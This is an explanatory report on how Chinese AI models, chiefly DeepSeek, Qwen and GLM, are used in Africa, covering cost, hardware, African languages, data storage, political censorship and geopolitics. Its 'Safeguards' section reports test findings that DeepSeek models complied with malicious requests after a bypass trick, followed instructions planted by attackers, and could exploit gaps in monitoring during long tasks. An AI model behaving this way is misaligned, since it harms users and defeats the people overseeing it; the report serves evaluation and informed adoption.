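Curacel, a Nigerian company that processes insurance claims, uses both Chinese and Western models. It uses the GLM models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI for high-volume work such as extracting data and sorting documents, and found the results comparable at lower cost. It still uses Western models for more complex or sensitive work, as Radio France Internationale reported in allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026). A company that divides its work this way can move part of it to or from DeepSeek when prices change.

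### Control and support

Some developers care more about control than price. 张 reports that African developers have likened using an American commercial model to renting a house, and using a Chinese one to owning a home. The comparison applies only when developers download the weights, as the Accra insurer did. A start-up that uses DeepSeek's API still depends on DeepSeek, and because it is billed in advance, it needs a way to pay abroad, just as it would with OpenAI.

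Other developers avoid DeepSeek out of the same concern for control. ADF Magazine's *China's DeepSeek chatbot expansion in Africa raises alarms* (2025) reports that James Ong'ang'a, who runs the Kenyan education company LoHo Learning, avoided it because he believed the Chinese government could access users' data. He preferred Western open models that run on local devices. ADF is a US military publication, but Ong'ang'a's quoted remarks come from Bloomberg. Gitau sees little difference between the foreign services. She told Bloomberg that for someone in Nairobi, the data will sit in either China or Texas.

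Gitau also told Xinhua that DeepSeek's research papers on mixture-of-experts design and reinforcement learning (training by reward) had changed how her team thinks about the resources it needs to build a capable system. Other developers say Chinese companies in general are easier to deal with. According to 张, a former senior adviser at Amazon's cloud business told reporters that some American AI firms put applicants to their developer programmes through a long review, while Chinese firms offer support more readily.

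In her Bloomberg interview, Gitau said that American companies had responded to DeepSeek's launch by releasing smaller models that need less computing power and offering start-ups more free computing credit. She thought that DeepSeek "did us all a favor" by showing these companies that Africa was a viable market. If she is right, DeepSeek has also helped some African developers who have never used it.

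### Scarce processors and the size of the model

Kenya has few graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that language models run best on. Michael Michie, whose start-up EverseTech builds local GPU infrastructure, told Xinhua that the shortage makes models that need less computing power easier to deploy, and that Chinese models also use fewer tokens for some tasks.

DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design reduces the computation needed to run its models. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses. A conventional model with 70 billion parameters uses all of them for every token, while V4.1-Flash uses at most 16 billion, so it needs less than a quarter of the computation. In principle, a company could serve about four times as many customers with the same GPUs.

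But the design does not reduce the memory the model needs. The table shows how much memory different models need at one byte per parameter, excluding the memory used for the text they process.

| Model | Parameters | Memory | Hardware that could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | about 550 GB | A server with eight 80 GB GPUs |
| Largest small version of R1 | 70 billion | about 70 GB | One 80 GB GPU, with little room to spare |
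| Uganda's Sunflower, larger model | 32 billion | about 32 GB | One 48 GB GPU |
| Uganda's Sunflower, smaller model | 14 billion | about 14 GB | One 24 GB gaming card |
| A small version of R1 | 7 billion | about 7 GB | A good laptop |

Gitau's statement that DeepSeek runs on "very simple machines" can only be true of the small versions, which DeepSeek released alongside R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek made them by training models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family on answers generated by R1. They are considerably less capable than the full R1 and are now old. The 7-billion-parameter version, which someone in Kampala could run on a laptop, is in a sense a Qwen model with some additional training by DeepSeek.

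The full model suits a cloud company, which can buy one large server and spread the cost over thousands of customers. Most African firms could not run V4.1-Flash themselves, which makes Huawei's bundle more attractive. Those that try come to depend on their chip and server suppliers, as allAfrica points out. Africa Briefing's *DeepSeek takes cheap AI across Africa* (2025) also lists unreliable electricity and patchy internet coverage as obstacles. A cheaper model does not remove these problems.

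### African languages

Sunflower, a Ugandan system that gives farmers weather forecasts and crop advice, often appears in articles about the success of Chinese AI in Africa. The continent has more than 2,000 living languages. In *Sunflower*, Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2026) argue that the leading models do well in a few widely spoken ones, such as Swahili and Yoruba, and neglect most of the rest. They thought it more efficient to concentrate on one region. They adapted Alibaba's Qwen 3 to Ugandan languages rather than training a model from scratch, and released the resulting models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, for others to use.

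Before choosing Qwen, the developers tried American tools from Meta and Google. Ernest Mwebaze, a former Google researcher who co-wrote the paper, found that Qwen handled Ugandan languages better, cost less and was easier to customise with local data. This is a little surprising, because Google and Meta have put a lot of work into African languages. Google has collaborated with African universities and released WAXAL, an open collection of speech data, and Meta's translation project covers more than 50 African languages, according to The Star's *Africa emerges as new arena in US-China competition over artificial intelligence* (2026).

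Sunflower now supports more than 30 languages. Its makers, Akera and colleagues, report from their own assessment that it understands most Ugandan languages better than any other model. That assessment covers only comprehension, but a farmer also needs the model to write clear advice in Lugbara or Runyankole, which is a separate and usually harder skill.

The finished Sunflower system contains no DeepSeek model, and press accounts of Mwebaze's comparison mention Alibaba, Meta and Google, so none of this is evidence about DeepSeek. Sunflower does support the argument for open weights, since Akera and colleagues could not have modified and republished a closed model. It also shows that developers who build on a Chinese model may not stay with its supplier. Sunflower's developers chose a Google model for another project, partly because of how Sunflower answered political questions.

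Gitau uses DeepSeek and speaks well of it, but she doesn't claim that it is good at African languages. She told Bloomberg that "everyone is still far", including Western models, in tokenisation, the step in which a model splits text into short pieces called tokens. This is a developer's impression, not a test score, but the problem is familiar. A model splits common English words into one or two tokens. Words from languages that were rare in its training data tend to take many more, and each extra token adds to the cost and the processing time. If Swahili took twice as many tokens as English, the Nairobi start-up's off-peak bill of $45 could rise to as much as $90, and DeepSeek would lose part of its price advantage unless rival models had the same difficulty.

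Qhala is looking at ways to use DeepSeek to develop cheaper models for African languages. Open weights let developers add a language such as Luganda to a model, but someone still has to collect text in that language. Like the Sunflower team, Qhala would need such text for training, and less than 1% of internet content is in African languages, according to Robert Lisinge of the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa, quoted by Xinhua.

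## Whether DeepSeek's spread gives China influence

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, believes that Chinese AI companies are winning users in countries the West neglects because state subsidies let them "basically undercut American companies based on price". He warned in the Financial Times that neglecting Africa could allow the spread of AI systems that don't fit democratic values. Microsoft sells rival chatbots and cloud services, and Smith also wants development banks to help pay for African data centres and electricity, which would make it cheaper for companies like Microsoft to expand there. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has said that the United States wins the AI contest if most of the world runs on American chips and models, and loses if it runs on Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's models.

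Chinese officials and state media emphasise access. The founder of a Chinese AI company argues in China Daily's *Chinese AI gains ground in Africa* (2026) that open models let small businesses experiment at low cost. Some Africans welcome the same models for their own reasons. According to 张, John Tanui, the principal secretary of Kenya's digital economy ministry, says African countries want to use both American and Chinese technology without choosing a side. Shikoh Gitau of Qhala thinks the rivalry helps African start-ups because DeepSeek's launch made American companies compete for them. Both have ties to Chinese suppliers, as Tanui's government uses a data centre that Huawei built and Qhala builds on DeepSeek.

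Others worry about dependence on any foreign supplier. In *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa’s AI Future*, Okolo (2026) argues that Chinese data centres and power projects could give Beijing leverage, while Western companies and donors push their own priorities on African governments. Sidney Essendi, a Kenyan AI strategist quoted by ADF Magazine, fears that Kenya will remain a consumer of AI unless it invests in its own.

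DeepSeek could give China influence through users' data, the political content of its answers, control over supply, or diplomatic weight. The table shows how each depends on the way people use the model.

| Channel | DeepSeek's app or API | Another company's cloud | A firm's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| User data | DeepSeek receives the data | The cloud company receives the data | The firm keeps the data |
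| Political content | Comes from training and DeepSeek's filters | Comes from training and any filters the host adds | Comes from training, unless the firm changes the model |
| Control over supply | DeepSeek | The cloud company | Chip and server suppliers |
| Diplomatic weight | Possible | Possible | Possible |

### User data

DeepSeek stores personal data in China, where the law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. ADF Magazine therefore has reason to describe the servers as accessible to the Chinese government, though it cites no case of officials reading an African user's chats. The risk also depends on what people type, since a confidential tender pasted in by a civil servant would be more useful to a foreign government than a farmer's question about maize blight.

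James Ong'ang'a of LoHo Learning, a Kenyan education company whose users include children, avoids DeepSeek for this reason. He prefers to run Western models on local devices, but running a DeepSeek model the same way would also keep the children's data away from China. Lawrence Nderu, a Kenyan computer scientist, makes this argument for local hosting in China Daily. Ong'ang'a's objection therefore applies most strongly to the app and DeepSeek's own API. If he ran the weights himself, his main remaining concern would be the content of the model's answers to children.

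### Political content in answers

Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that harms the nation's image. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. When they asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of the time, while GPT-4o never refused. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel peace laureate, as a Japanese scientist. The gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology can't fully explain the gap on political questions.

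Newer DeepSeek models still refuse often, though the rate depends heavily on the questions. In September 2026 the German company Aleph Alpha published a test of 967 questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. V4-Pro refused about two-thirds of them, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments, so it benefits when Chinese models look bad. In *Model Audit*, which covers many countries, V4-Pro refused 22.5% of prompts and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%. Some refusals to answer questions about leaders outside China cited a policy of non-interference, so a user in Kampala might get one when asking about Uganda's president.

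Slanted answers are harder for users to notice than refusals. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested for them with 190 free-response questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. That December, CAISI used a larger set of questions and found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 agreed with about 26% of party talking points when asked in Chinese. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary used the September results to declare that "American AI dominates". Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek's V4-Pro covers capability and cost but not censorship.

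*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, October 2026) is the most recent test that includes V4.1-Flash. It tested Chinese, American and other models on hundreds of questions in English, Russian, Spanish and two forms of written Chinese. DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions. Most models, including American ones, favoured China more when asked in simplified Chinese. The bias usually weakened when Chinese models worked as software agents, so a developer in Nairobi who uses DeepSeek to write code in English will probably see less of it than these question-and-answer tests suggest. The languages did not include Swahili or Amharic, so the results are a weak guide to the answers Hana, the student in Addis Ababa, would get in Amharic.

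Chinese models also differ in how often their answers contain propaganda framing. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), human reviewers read each model's answers to 32 political questions in Chinese and found such framing in 78% of DeepSeek's answers, 94% of Qwen's and none of GLM's. The Nigerian insurance platform Curacel uses the GLM model family.

It is less certain how much of the bias remains when another company hosts the model. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026) compared R1 on DeepSeek's own service with a copy hosted by Amazon. They asked 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and measured how far each model's answers departed from those of the others. R1 stood out clearly on DeepSeek's service but not on Amazon's, and it stood out on neither when asked 100 questions about American politics. This suggests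 that much of R1's censorship came from DeepSeek's service. However, according to an East Asia Forum article summarised in IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026), censorship persists when people run DeepSeek's weights privately.

Both could be right, because Arbabi and Kerschbaum tested whether a model differs from its mostly Western peers, and Amazon's copy could have passed that test while censoring some answers. R1 is also nearly two years old, so the result may not apply to V4.1-Flash.

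A firm that has a model's weights can try to remove the censorship and bias that remain. The American company CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek's V4 Flash and found that it could undo the censorship, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. In October 2026, another company, Interpretic AI, released a Qwen model with the censorship removed, but *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no independent replication of the company's measurements. Ozerov tested several modified versions of Qwen and found that they leaned less towards China, although the original bias sometimes returned.

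Switching to an American model does not remove Chinese influence entirely. In a study described by Fortune (2026), researchers asked American models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. State media can affect a model's answers through the training data, wherever the developer is based.

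### The Sunflower test

The China Media Project, a research group, questioned Sunflower, the Ugandan system built on Alibaba's Qwen. The group asked several questions in Luganda, three times each, but did not report how many. Sunflower gave balanced answers on Taiwan's history, but it described China as a democracy with Chinese characteristics, avoided criticism of China's human rights record, and firmly denied that Xi Jinping is a dictator. When asked about Chinese competition with Ugandan businesses, it mentioned only benefits in two answers. In the third, it added that competition had forced entrepreneurs to work harder to stay in business.

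Sunflower also softened criticism of Uganda's government. Ugandan members of parliament set their own salaries, which are among the highest in the world and have caused public anger. Qwen described the controversy, while Sunflower attributed the salaries to members' hard work and the need to attract talent.

That bias can't simply have come from Qwen. Sunflower's developers may have introduced it unintentionally, for example if much of their Luganda training text came from official documents. They also worked with the Ugandan government, which had an interest in favourable answers, but the China Media Project offers no evidence that the government requested them. With open weights, a local developer can remove the Chinese government's positions from a model, but can also add positions that suit its own government.

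The test is too small to show how often either bias occurs. It has no total, scoring method or non-Chinese model for comparison, so it is best read as a set of examples. It also involved Qwen, not DeepSeek.

### Safeguards

DeepSeek's models have also had weak protection against misuse. In CAISI's 2025 tests, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by attackers.

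AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that, in more recent testing, DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls than earlier versions but could still exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), but Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek could not revise the findings.

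These weaknesses are a good reason for the Accra insurer to test its system before connecting it to customer records. They are much weaker evidence of Chinese influence, because a criminal in any country can exploit them.

### Control of clouds and chips

Okolo reports that Huawei has pledged more than $400 million for African data centres and 5G laboratories. She also cites estimates that Chinese companies finance about ten times more new electricity generation on the continent than American companies. Only about 5% of African AI researchers can get the computing power they need, so whoever owns the machines has considerable bargaining power.

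DeepSeek adds to this power when a company rents it from Huawei, as part of the bundles that Huawei promotes. But Huawei's position does not depend on DeepSeek, because Huawei already runs data centres for African customers and could run other open models in them.

A firm that runs the weights itself still depends on hardware suppliers, but they may not be Chinese. If the Accra insurer rents Nvidia chips from Amazon, American companies control the system its Chinese model runs on, and US export rules could affect it more than any decision by the Chinese government. This supports the argument that a country needs several suppliers, whichever model it prefers.

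### State subsidies and DeepSeek's prices

State support for Chinese technology in Africa is well documented. It includes the loan for Kenya's Konza data centre and, according to allAfrica, training, technical help and sometimes free computing capacity. But Smith's claim about subsidies in the Financial Times included no figures to show that state money lowers DeepSeek's own prices. DeepSeek could still benefit indirectly, for instance from cheap electricity or computing.

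DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design explains at least some of its low price. In November 2026, independent hosts on OpenRouter briefly offered even lower prices. If they can make money at those prices, DeepSeek doesn't need a subsidy to run the model cheaply. But the hosts may have been selling at a loss to win customers. They also didn't have to pay for training, so this comparison can't show whether DeepSeek's training was subsidized.

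American companies sometimes match DeepSeek's prices without Chinese state money. In September 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In May 2026 it found that V4-Pro was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks; its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. At the token prices CAISI listed, the Nairobi start-up's 100,000 exchanges would have cost $348 with V4-Pro and $300 with GPT-5.4 mini, if both used the same number of tokens.

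DeepSeek's advantage over similar American models is real but uneven, and efficiency could account for much of it. Smith has not shown that Chinese state finance explains why DeepSeek is cheap, though he may be right that such finance makes it hard for American companies to compete in building African data centres.

### Diplomacy and policy responses

At the BRICS summit in September 2026, Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI community for cooperation on language models, applications and technical training, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *China’s AI push to the Global South* (2026). BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, includes Ethiopia, Egypt and South Africa. DeepSeek's popularity helps make this offer credible, but it also depends on Chinese companies continuing to release good models, and DeepSeek's December 2026 policy allows it to withhold its most capable models.

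It is hard to show that use of DeepSeek wins China diplomatic support. China led a United Nations resolution on AI capacity-building in 2024, before R1 was released. Outside China, DeepSeek's highest market shares are in Belarus, Cuba and Russia, which were close to Beijing long before they had DeepSeek. DeepSeek's influence on technical standards seems limited so far. Its API accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so developers can easily switch to another provider.

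The United States has responded with an export programme. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. Selected packages can receive government loans and guarantees. This addresses Smith's complaint about finance, but a government that buys a complete package could come to depend on American suppliers for all of it. But Washington has also cut other support. Okolo notes that it backed many digital projects in Africa before it dismantled its aid agency, USAID.

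African governments have mostly tried to avoid committing to a single foreign partner. More than 20 countries have national AI strategies or policy frameworks, and the African Union adopted a continental strategy in 2024. Kenya's strategy includes AI sovereignty, which Nderu interprets as using open models to train local researchers and build datasets that African institutions own. Ghana has agreed a $1 billion deal with the United Arab Emirates for an AI and innovation hub.

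Okolo wants African countries to share computing infrastructure and write rules that deal explicitly with foreign influence, but money is a serious obstacle. African AI start-ups raised $14 million in the third quarter of 2025, about 0.03% of the world total, so most of them will probably keep building on foreign models.
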